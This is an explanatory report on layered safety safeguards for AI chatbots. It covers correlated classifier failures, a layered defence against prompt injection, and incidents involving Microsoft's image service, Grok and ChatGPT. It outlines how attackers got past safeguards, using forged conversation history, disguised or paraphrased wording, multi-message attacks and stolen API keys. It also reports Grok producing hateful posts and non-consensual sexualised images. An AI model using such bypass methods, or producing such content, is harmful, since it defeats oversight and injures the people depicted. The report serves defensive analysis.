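Four of the seven safeguards hardly affected the attacker's prompts, and the models were old and weak, so these percentages are weak evidence about a current product. However, testing safeguards separately also overstated the protection on a second model, Llama 2, where the predicted share of requests passing the six safeguards was 1.3% and the actual share was 6.3%. Even the strong guard classifier's performance varied with the attack, letting through 3% of requests under one kind of automated search for wording and 19% under another.

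### Where shared failures come from

Engineers encountered this problem before AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Different AI models also make similar mistakes. The paper cites Nogueira and colleagues, who tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

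A classifier and a chatbot trained on similar examples of harmful requests will probably miss some of the same requests. Eslamimehr also lists shared base models, policies and infrastructure as causes. Training them separately, as OpenAI does with its biology refusals and classifiers, should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, because some requests are hard for any system to judge. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on the calculation method. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained 71% of the association between most of their safeguards on one model and 34% on the other. Neither study could show how much of the rest came from similar training.

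A forged conversation record can defeat several safety layers, even when each works as designed, because it misleads both the model and any classifier that reads it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes newer classifiers that judge each reply in the context of the conversation, so they depend on the same record as the model.

The checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover even more, examining everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They can catch a dangerous instruction in a document, but a convincing false document could mislead both the checks and the model. Another classifier that reads the same material would not help much. The application has to verify the material or consult a separate source, as the shoe shop could by checking its sales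 records before granting a discount.

Developers can also limit who can change the context. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that new API accounts could no longer edit the earlier conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic made this change to stop competitors from copying its models, but it also removes one way to give a model a false conversation history.

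Another cause is that filters are often smaller than the models they guard, since they have to check a lot of traffic with little compute. Patil notes that attackers can exploit this gap with a disguised request that the model may understand but the filter cannot. Several small filters may all have this limitation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves an extreme version of it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though an attacker can easily construct the harmful prompts. The theorem does not show that any particular chatbot is such a model. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe.

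Reading the model's internal activity partly avoids this gap in ability, but it isn't enough either. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes was good at separating ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, yet it blocked only 30 of 800 prompts that the attacker had optimised.

Layers can also miss the same request because each examines too little of the conversation. If the checks on requests and replies each examine one exchange at a time, neither can recognise a prohibited request spread over several messages, even though the model receives them all. A third check with the same limit would miss it too. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that extend across many requests.

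Finally, some versions of a product lack a layer. In the opening example, removing one of three independent layers raises the combined miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. OpenAI does not run its reasoning monitor on one of its older interfaces. Anthropic made an exception to its 30-day rule for some business customers, who could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until Anthropic finished a system for storing the data on the customers' own cloud servers. In the meantime, Anthropic would have no stored conversations from those customers to review.

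Updates can also reach different versions at different times. In August 2026, Anthropic's revised biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps before the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That update made the classifier less strict, so the delay inconvenienced biologists without weakening the protection. A similar delay in fixing a bypass would leave the attack working for some users.

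### A layered defence for chatbots that read documents

If layers overlap because they examine the same material in similar ways, placing them at different points in the application should help. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues tested such a design in June 2026 in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They built a customer-service chatbot that searched 500 documents and ran it with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

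The first layer checks the user's message against a list of suspicious patterns and runs a classifier on it. The second labels each piece of text as coming from the deployer, the document store or the user, and instructs the model to take rules only from the deployer's text. It also scans retrieved documents for planted instructions. The third checks the reply for leaked instructions, prohibited content or a departure from the chatbot's assigned role.

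Some of the test attacks came from users and others from planted documents. The researchers call both prompt injection, though a user's attempt to talk the model out of its rules is more specifically a jailbreak. All the attacks relied on wording. The planted documents arrived through ordinary channels such as reviews and support tickets, so nobody had to tamper with the application.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged across the three models. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates what the layers would achieve together if they were independent. It multiplies the shares of attacks that each layer let through alone, relative to no defence.

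| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Estimate for independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| Message check | 44.2% | |
| Labels and document scan | 51.8% | |
| Reply check | 38.6% | |
| Message check, labels and document scan | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Message check and reply check | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Labels, document scan and reply check | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 17.3% |

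The full system did better than it would have if its layers failed independently. This is plausible because the document scan can stop attacks hidden in documents, which the message check cannot. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the patterns and thresholds could work around them. The researchers also included paraphrases of the same attacks in their data, and do not mention preventing versions of one attack from appearing in both the training and test sets. The classifier may therefore have trained on attacks very similar to those it was tested on.

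The researchers reviewed 32 attacks that got past all three layers:

| Reason given for the miss | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording that the message check did not recognise | 12 |
| Instructions in documents that were implied and not stated as commands | 8 |
| A change in the chatbot's role too slight to trigger the reply check | 7 |
| An attack built up over several messages | 5 |

This classification usually names one layer for each failure, but every successful attack also got past the others. The twelve cases of unfamiliar wording also got past the reply check. The two failures may be correlated, since both checks use the same small language model to represent the meaning of text. The document scan also uses a reduced version of the message check's pattern list. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether replacing these shared parts would catch more attacks.

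Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. The described sources add up to 2,240 attacks, but the dataset table lists 2,840. The researchers tested each attack as a single message, yet attributed five misses to attacks that span several messages. They also claim the layers' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1.

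The full system blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless requests, compared with 5.1% for the message check alone. This is also odd, because adding checks should not unblock a request that the first one blocked. The researchers suggest that the second layer removes attacks before they reach the third, but that would not explain fewer errors on harmless requests.

### The safety margin

Developers sometimes block harmless requests to leave a safety margin. A request must look very clearly safe to pass Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, where helpful and dangerous research can look alike, Anthropic initially blocked almost all queries.

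The margin gives the classifier room for error. A jailbreak that makes a request look somewhat safer than it is may unlock only content in the margin, not the dangerous content beyond it. Anthropic classifies the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this kind. A margin is less useful against false context, because a convincing forged history could make a dangerous request look clearly safe.

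Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the developer makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99 harmful requests but blocks 5% of harmless ones, it will stop four more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those four requests could lead to, so developers accept more wrongly blocked requests when screening for biological weapons than for insults.

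These numbers are invented, but the published rates show why small percentages matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to a weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its index. These rates use different units (requests, sessions and test tasks), so they don't show which system is stricter.

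With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities, so a lower intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier has become more accurate.

Adding layers tends to increase these errors, since any one layer can block a request. Three independent layers that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 3%. The total is lower when layers wrongly block the same requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, 60% of a set of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each ran alone, compared with 81% if their errors had been independent. But when the researchers combined the safeguards, the system refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had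 refused alone. Some safeguards had changed the text or the model's behaviour in ways that affected the others.

### Cost and detection

Defenders of layered safety can reply that layers are useful even if they don't stop every attack, because the extra work may discourage an attacker and each failed attempt is a chance to catch one. Anthropic takes this view. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can stop them before people use them at scale. Participants in an early bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which makes large numbers of failed attempts more expensive.

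If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If a weakness shared by the layers raises the chance of success to 5% per attempt, the attacker succeeds about one time in three. Without detection, a patient attacker will probably succeed eventually in either case.

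The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. Someone who discovers a shared weakness can use it again or pass it on, so most of the effort falls on the first person to find it. Later attacks may produce no failed attempts for anyone to notice. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can defeat a whole pipeline of safeguards, not just its individual parts. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models have used thousands of fake accounts.

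Safety layers may help an attacker learn which attempts fail, for example by displaying a notice when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic said it initially hid one group of Fable 5 safeguards because "visible safeguards can be probed" and so take longer to make robust (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later reversed the decision and apologised, saying users should know which safeguards apply to them. Keeping the safeguards secret would also have made it harder for harmless users to understand and report mistaken blocks.

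The reply is therefore strongest when failed attempts are recorded and the developer can fix a weakness before it spreads. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's suspension in June 2026. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

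## When have manipulated chatbots produced harmful content?

In four public cases since 2024, deployed AI products have produced harmful content. Outsiders used stolen credentials to reach an image generator run by Microsoft. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, posted false and antisemitic claims after changes to its instructions. Grok later edited photographs of real people into sexualised images at users' request, and ChatGPT produced violent images in response to a misleading request. Outsiders clearly manipulated the application only in the Microsoft case, though the public evidence leaves some details of each case unresolved.

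### Stolen access to Microsoft's image generator

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses use OpenAI's models, which at the time included DALL·E, an image generator with the same kinds of safety layers as a chatbot. Each customer's software identified itself with a secret API key. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images. It traced the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139, which had stolen the keys and was selling access.

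Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024, and a federal judge in Virginia let it seize a website it considered central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft named four defendants in its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February. They appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings, but it describes the safety layers in unusual detail.

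Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft did not name the celebrities and kept the images out of its court filings. The victims also included the customers whose keys the group stole. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides those involved into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and supplied it to others, and users who made the images.

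Microsoft limited the service to customers who met its eligibility rules. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL·E's training data. Classifiers checked requests and results for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content. The service also rewrote image requests to make them safer. An abuse monitor checked each customer's use for suspicious patterns, and employees could review what it flagged.

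The stolen keys let the group bypass the eligibility rules because the service treated its requests as coming from the customers who owned the keys. This probably also made the abuse harder to detect, since the abuse monitor examined activity by customer.

Microsoft also alleges that the group's software tried to stop the service from rewriting requests and reported when a filter had rejected one, which helped the group learn what would get through. According to Microsoft, the software could also remove the embedded information that identifies an image as AI-generated.

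Microsoft does not explain exactly how the prohibited images passed the content filters. Users may have found wording that the classifiers missed, or preventing the rewriting may have been enough. Some of the stolen keys may also have belonged to customers with relaxed filters, which Microsoft allows for approved businesses. If Microsoft's account is accurate, the group manipulated the application, but jailbreaks may also have contributed. Three of the alleged users apparently gained access without making anything prohibited, so producing harmful images was a separate step from gaining access.

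The seizure disrupted the group. Its members speculated about the lawsuit in their online channels, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One of these emails mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users, but the sender had a reason to exaggerate the size of someone else's operation. Microsoft acknowledged that "no disruption is complete in one day".

Seizing a website also does not stop companies from exposing more keys. Microsoft believes the group collected at least some keys from public sources, where companies can accidentally leave them when publishing code, but it does not know how the group obtained all of them. It advises customers to replace keys regularly or use a login system that gives each person or program a defined role. Some of the defendants allegedly had similar software for services from Google and other companies, so better protection at Microsoft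 alone would not have stopped their operation.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI both develops and deploys Grok. People can use it privately, through its own website and app or a tab inside the social network X, or publicly, by tagging the @Grok account in a discussion on X. The account then posts a reply that everyone reading the discussion can see. A bad change to its system prompt can therefore affect many people who never chose to use a chatbot.

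At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the Grok account's system prompt so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. xAI called this "an unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began making false claims about a genocide of white South Africans, even in replies to questions on other subjects. The claims misled readers and repeated a racist conspiracy theory, though the public reports do not identify particular people they harmed.

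xAI's own review process was the first safety layer to fail. An employee bypassed the company's code review to make the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI did not identify the employee or disclose the new wording. Grok described the prompt's instructions to users, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent such details. Outsiders cannot verify xAI's claim that the change was unauthorised.

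Grok appeared to work normally the next day, and xAI began publishing its system prompts for public review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Around the time of the May incident, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. When The Decoder reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same change had caused it.

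The next failure was xAI's own mistake. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, it released an update that restored old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler publicly on X, sometimes without provocation. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

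xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. They blamed three, which encouraged Grok not to worry about causing offence, to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. The lines do not sound extreme, but together they led Grok to favour engagement over its other values. When earlier posts in a discussion contained hate speech, Grok was more likely to continue in the same spirit.

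As with customer reviews on shopping sites, posts by strangers reached the model as part of its context, and xAI's instructions made it give them too much weight. The posts did not need to contain a hidden command, so this was not necessarily prompt injection. Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and therefore open to manipulation. Both explanations can be true, since some users did provoke Grok and the old instructions would have made that easier. Without the full logs, outsiders cannot tell how many of the replies were provoked.

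In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said he was not surprised. He noted that developers initially train language models on unfiltered internet text and that the models do not precisely understand their system prompts. xAI had to run experiments to find the harmful lines in its own instructions, which supports his view. A few ordinary-sounding sentences in those instructions overrode the training that should have made Grok refuse to write such things. In its statement, xAI does not mention any filter that checked the replies before the account posted them.

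xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Within about a week it was adjusting the prompts again. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that Grok, when users asked for its surname, searched the web and found jokes about the July failure, which it then repeated. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The repair had removed the old instructions, but the chatbot's earlier output was now on the web, and its search tool could bring it back.

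Publishing the prompts after the May incident did not prevent the July one. Public review helps only if someone notices a bad instruction in the published version and xAI responds before Grok has posted many replies. It helps less when other code adds instructions missing from the published version. xAI's statement suggests that this happened in July, but the company did not specify exactly which instructions were public at the time.

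### Grok's edits of real photographs

In late 2025, people began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. X users could ask @Grok in a public reply to alter a picture someone else had posted. X had introduced an editing feature for real photos on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

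In most of these cases, users plainly asked Grok for the edit they wanted, and Grok made it. They didn't have to change the conversation record, steal an account or disguise the request, so the typical case was neither application-level manipulation nor a jailbreak.

It is less clear whether a safety layer failed or was missing. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited the sexualisation of children, so xAI had promised to prevent at least the images of children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted an early January post from the @Grok account, "we've identified lapses in safeguards", as Grok's response. But the chatbot normally writes the account's posts, and it may not know what its developers have found. The public record does not show which checks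 xAI had in place for edited photographs of adults.

Several groups tried to measure the number of images:

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European research group | 20,000 images from @Grok, 25 December to 1 January | 53% included people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | Grok's posts over nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
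| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | A sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, over 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children |

The figures differ partly because the groups counted different things. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used the category "minimal clothing", which could include a swimsuit picture that nobody would consider abusive. The collection dates in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) begin four days before the editing feature launched, so some of those images probably did not come from it. The New York Times (2026) called its estimate conservative and counted only images of women.

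The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled Grok images as sexualised and applied that share to all 4.6 million images, which gave an estimate of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It estimated that 23,338 showed children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so another random sample could easily have produced one several thousand higher or lower. The group did not examine the original photographs, the requests or whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. It therefore cannot establish how many images were edits of real people against their will, but even a small fraction of three million would be a large number.

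The people in the photographs suffered most of the harm. They included schoolchildren and politicians as well as celebrities. One of them, the British MP Jess Asato, later asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

### Different rules for different versions of Grok

On 9 January 2026, X limited image editing through the @Grok account to paying users. The company argued that this would make abusers easier to hold accountable. The British prime minister's office complained that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

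These rules did not apply equally to every way of using Grok. The table is based on Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*.

| Way of using Grok | Access to image tools after 9 January | Rule for real people in revealing clothing after 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging @Grok publicly on X | Paying users only | No edits for any user |
| The Grok tab inside X | Free | No such images where they are illegal |
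| Grok's separate website and app | Free | The website still made such an image in a test on 15 January |

Futurism (2026) cited a *Wired* report that the separate website continued to produce extremely graphic images of people without their consent, at no charge, after X had restricted the public account and before the second announcement. Even the new rule for the public account may not have worked immediately. The Washington Times (2026) noted on 15 January that several reports had contradicted X's announcement.

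Reuters then tested what remained possible. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to make them sexually provocative or humiliating. They told it that the people shown had not consented. Their results, published in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, were:

| Dates of the test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
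|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first test, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the image to degrade someone. Across both tests, Grok described only seven requests as inappropriate. Some other requests failed with an error message or no response, so a failed request did not always mean that a safety layer had worked.

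The lower rate in the second test may reflect a fix, but with so few requests it could also be chance. xAI gave the reporters no explanation and responded only by accusing the media of lying. The reporters found that the public @Grok account had stopped producing such images in large numbers, but the chatbot continued to produce them. The report does not separate the tab inside X from the website and app, so it does not show whether the restrictions worked differently in the tab.

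Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This is good evidence that existing methods could have stopped the plain requests. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show how any of the four chatbots would have handled those.

Taking posts down did not always remove the images either. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the stored picture remained available to anyone with its direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

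IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated material was still on xAI's platform. The report concerns hosting, and old images can remain online after the chatbot has stopped making new ones. In October, the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its inquiry. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed the European Commission's own inquiry.

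### Mindgard's violent images from ChatGPT

In June 2026 the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had got ChatGPT to produce graphic images of violence, serious injury and sexualised scenes. They used a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt. The altered prompt misled the model about an existing picture but did not ask for violent or sexual content, and ChatGPT supplied the disturbing details itself.

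The researchers jailbroke the ordinary product, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they changed the conversation record, a label or any other part of the application. Reports differ on which model they tested. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.4, which was no longer the newest public version, while TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) refers to the current version of ChatGPT.

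According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, classifiers first evaluate a user's image request. If it passes, a separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies examines both the finished picture and everything given to the image generator. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) points out that none of these checks stopped Mindgard's request.

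The first check probably missed the request because its words were harmless. The last check's failure is harder to explain because that check had access to the picture. It may have failed because of the same false premise as the image generator, which would make this a correlated failure. OpenAI also permits some violent material for educational, historical, artistic or news purposes, so the check cannot block every picture that contains blood, and it may have classified these images as exceptions. OpenAI did not explain what happened in its public statement.

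The immediate harm was to the researchers. One of them, Jim Nightingale, said the images left him in tears. He argued that a dead woman in one image must have been based on a real person or on several murdered women. Image models learn from pictures of real people, but this does not prove that the image reproduced a particular victim.

Mindgard's earlier findings involved a more direct risk to real people. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) says that researchers discovered on 1 January 2026 that they could get ChatGPT to make sexualised images of both fictitious and real people. Mindgard reported this to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Malwarebytes reports that Mindgard altered the prompt and still got similar results.

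Something similar happened in June. Mindgard had reported the violent images in May and at first received only an automated reply, according to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026). After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of request. Mindgard replied that small changes to the wording got past them.

Both statements can be true, because OpenAI said that it had added safeguards, not that the technique no longer worked. Mindgard showed that the problem remained, but the press accounts do not report how often its new requests succeeded, so it is hard to judge how much the safeguards helped. If they cut the success rate from 50% to 5% per attempt, for example, that would be an improvement, but someone who made 20 independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one prohibited image.

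A later test suggests that success rates matter here. In July 2026, Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok and provided a video of a successful attempt. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard responded that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A weakness that appears in two companies' products cannot be entirely due to a mistake in ChatGPT's application. Mindgard sells AI security services, so it benefits from publicity about such weaknesses, but OpenAI added safeguards, which suggests that the ChatGPT finding was real.

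In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that researchers had got newer image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude images. The report shows that wording could still get past these models' safeguards, though it does not establish that the researchers used Mindgard's technique.

### Causes and repairs compared

The four cases include at least five different failures, because Grok's two instruction problems in 2025 had separate causes.

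| Failure | Main cause | Repair | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Manipulation of the application by outsiders, possibly with jailbreaks | Lawsuit and seizure of a website | Disrupted the group, but Microsoft did not claim to have ended the activity |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change by an employee | Prompt change reversed, prompts published | The false claims stopped, but a different change caused harm in July |
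| Grok, July 2025 | Deployer's own mistake, made worse by some users' posts | Old code removed, system restructured | New problems with Grok's searches within about a week |
| Grok's photo edits, 2025–26 | Ordinary requests that no layer stopped | Different restrictions for each version | Far fewer images from the public account, but the chatbot continued |
| ChatGPT's violent images, 2026 | Jailbreak | Safeguards against that type of request | Mindgard got past them with small changes |

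Changes to the application were easier to reverse than the other causes. In May and July 2025, xAI could compare the faulty version of Grok with an earlier one, find what had changed and remove it. As far as the public record shows, those faults did not return. Later problems arose because xAI kept changing the product without preventing new bad changes from reaching users. xAI could have reduced this risk by testing each new set of instructions before release, especially on discussions that contained hate speech, and by checking replies before the account posted them.

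Microsoft could not remove the cause in the same way because customers held the keys. It could cancel a stolen key, but another customer might then expose one. Limiting where a key works and what it can do would reduce the damage from each theft. Keeping content filters equally strict for trusted customers would also help, although some legitimate customers need more permissive settings.

OpenAI's problem was the hardest to fix because a safeguard that recognises one wording may miss a paraphrase, and there are practically unlimited paraphrases. A better check of the finished image would be more promising, since a violent image is violent however the user asked for it. But this check would probably also block some medical, historical and artistic images that OpenAI wants to allow.

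Grok's photo edits should have been easier to prevent, because users made their intentions plain and rival chatbots refused the same kind of request. xAI could have applied one rule to every version of Grok, or suspended the editing of real people's photographs until it had a rule that worked. Instead, its restrictions depended on which version a person used, whether they had paid and where they lived. This failure produced more harmful images than any other case here, although it required no manipulation of the application and usually no clever wording.

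## How do outsiders test the safety layers of a live chatbot?

OpenAI and Mindgard disagreed about how well ChatGPT's new safeguards worked, and outsiders could not settle the disagreement because only OpenAI could tell which of its checks had run. Most outside testers have the same access as any user or paying customer, so they send requests, read the replies and infer what happened in between.

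### What a tester can observe

A safety layer that stops a request usually leaves some visible sign:

| What the tester sees | Layer it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot declines in its own words | Refusal training or the system prompt | Some applications display a prewritten refusal after a classifier blocks the request |
| A notice that another model will answer | A classifier that controls the choice of model | The tester may go on to score the wrong model's reply |
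| Text appears and then disappears | A check on replies | Several different checks could have removed it |
| An error message or no reply | Any filter | It may be an ordinary technical fault |
| The developer suspends the account | Account enforcement | It may follow a pattern of requests, not the latest one |

When prohibited content gets through, the tester can't tell whether a classifier labeled it harmless or never ran.

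Many testers use the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software reaches the model, instead of the consumer product. An API suits large tests because a program can send thousands of requests and record the replies. The tester can also usually choose an exact version of the model. But the tester then takes the deployer's place, writing the system prompt, supplying the conversation record and often setting how much the model reasons before it answers, and so controls much more than a person using the ChatGPT app does.

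A consumer chatbot can be more or less safe than API tests suggest. It may have extra filters and stricter instructions, which would make it safer. But it may also search the web, remember earlier conversations and use tools, and each of these can bring in false information that the API test never included.

### Measures of robustness

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce something the safety layers should have stopped. Its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester tries 100 prohibited requests ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 5% whether the successes came from 50 different requests or from five that succeeded every time, but the tester got half of the prohibited material in the first case and only a twentieth in the second.

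A count of universal jailbreaks measures whether an attacker can reuse one technique across dangerous requests. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A technique that works on 70% of them isn't included, although it would still be very useful to an attacker.

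FAR.AI also estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by testing candidates at random. If one candidate in 50 qualifies and each costs $4 to test, the average search costs $200. If none of the tested candidates qualifies, the tester can only give a minimum cost. After 1,000 failures, for example, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about three candidates in 1,000 would succeed. The average search would then take more than 330 candidates and cost more than $1,300. These prices are invented, but any such minimum depends partly on how many candidates the tester tried. Another 1,000 failures would roughly double it without any change to the chatbot.

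### Covert tests of live platforms

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four live platforms and obtained a feasible attack plan from each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public that November, names the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

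Safeguards responded on every platform. GAO reports refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, so layers at several points in the application detected a problem. GAO then got past them with what it calls common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. It checked whether the plans were viable through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Few chatbot tests include such checks, which make it harder to dismiss the plans as alarming text that would not have worked.

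GAO attributes the results to its prompts, which suggests that it used jailbreaks rather than manipulating the application. However, prompts alone do not restore a suspended account, so GAO's tests may have involved more than prompts on at least one platform.

One plan per platform is too few to estimate a success rate. GAO showed that its testers could succeed, but an ordinary user might fail, and GAO notes that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience. GAO labelled the platforms A to D in its results table, so readers cannot tell which company's chatbot produced each result. Even with the names, the platforms would be hard to compare because GAO gave half of them a different task.

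The information in the plans was not new. GAO says the platforms contributed speed, assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. That speed could matter a great deal to an attacker with little patience or expertise, but measuring the difference would require a second group of testers doing the same work without a chatbot. The suspensions also have some value that the final result doesn't reflect. GAO faced no risk of arrest, but a real attacker who triggers a suspension may give the company a reason to examine the account.

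Officials from the four companies told GAO that they would continue to improve safety. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation, had been less hopeful, however, after trying one jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms in late 2025. In *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (March 2026), they judged with moderate confidence that safety measures were unlikely to improve much unless the products became less useful to legitimate users.

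### Testing many fixed attacks

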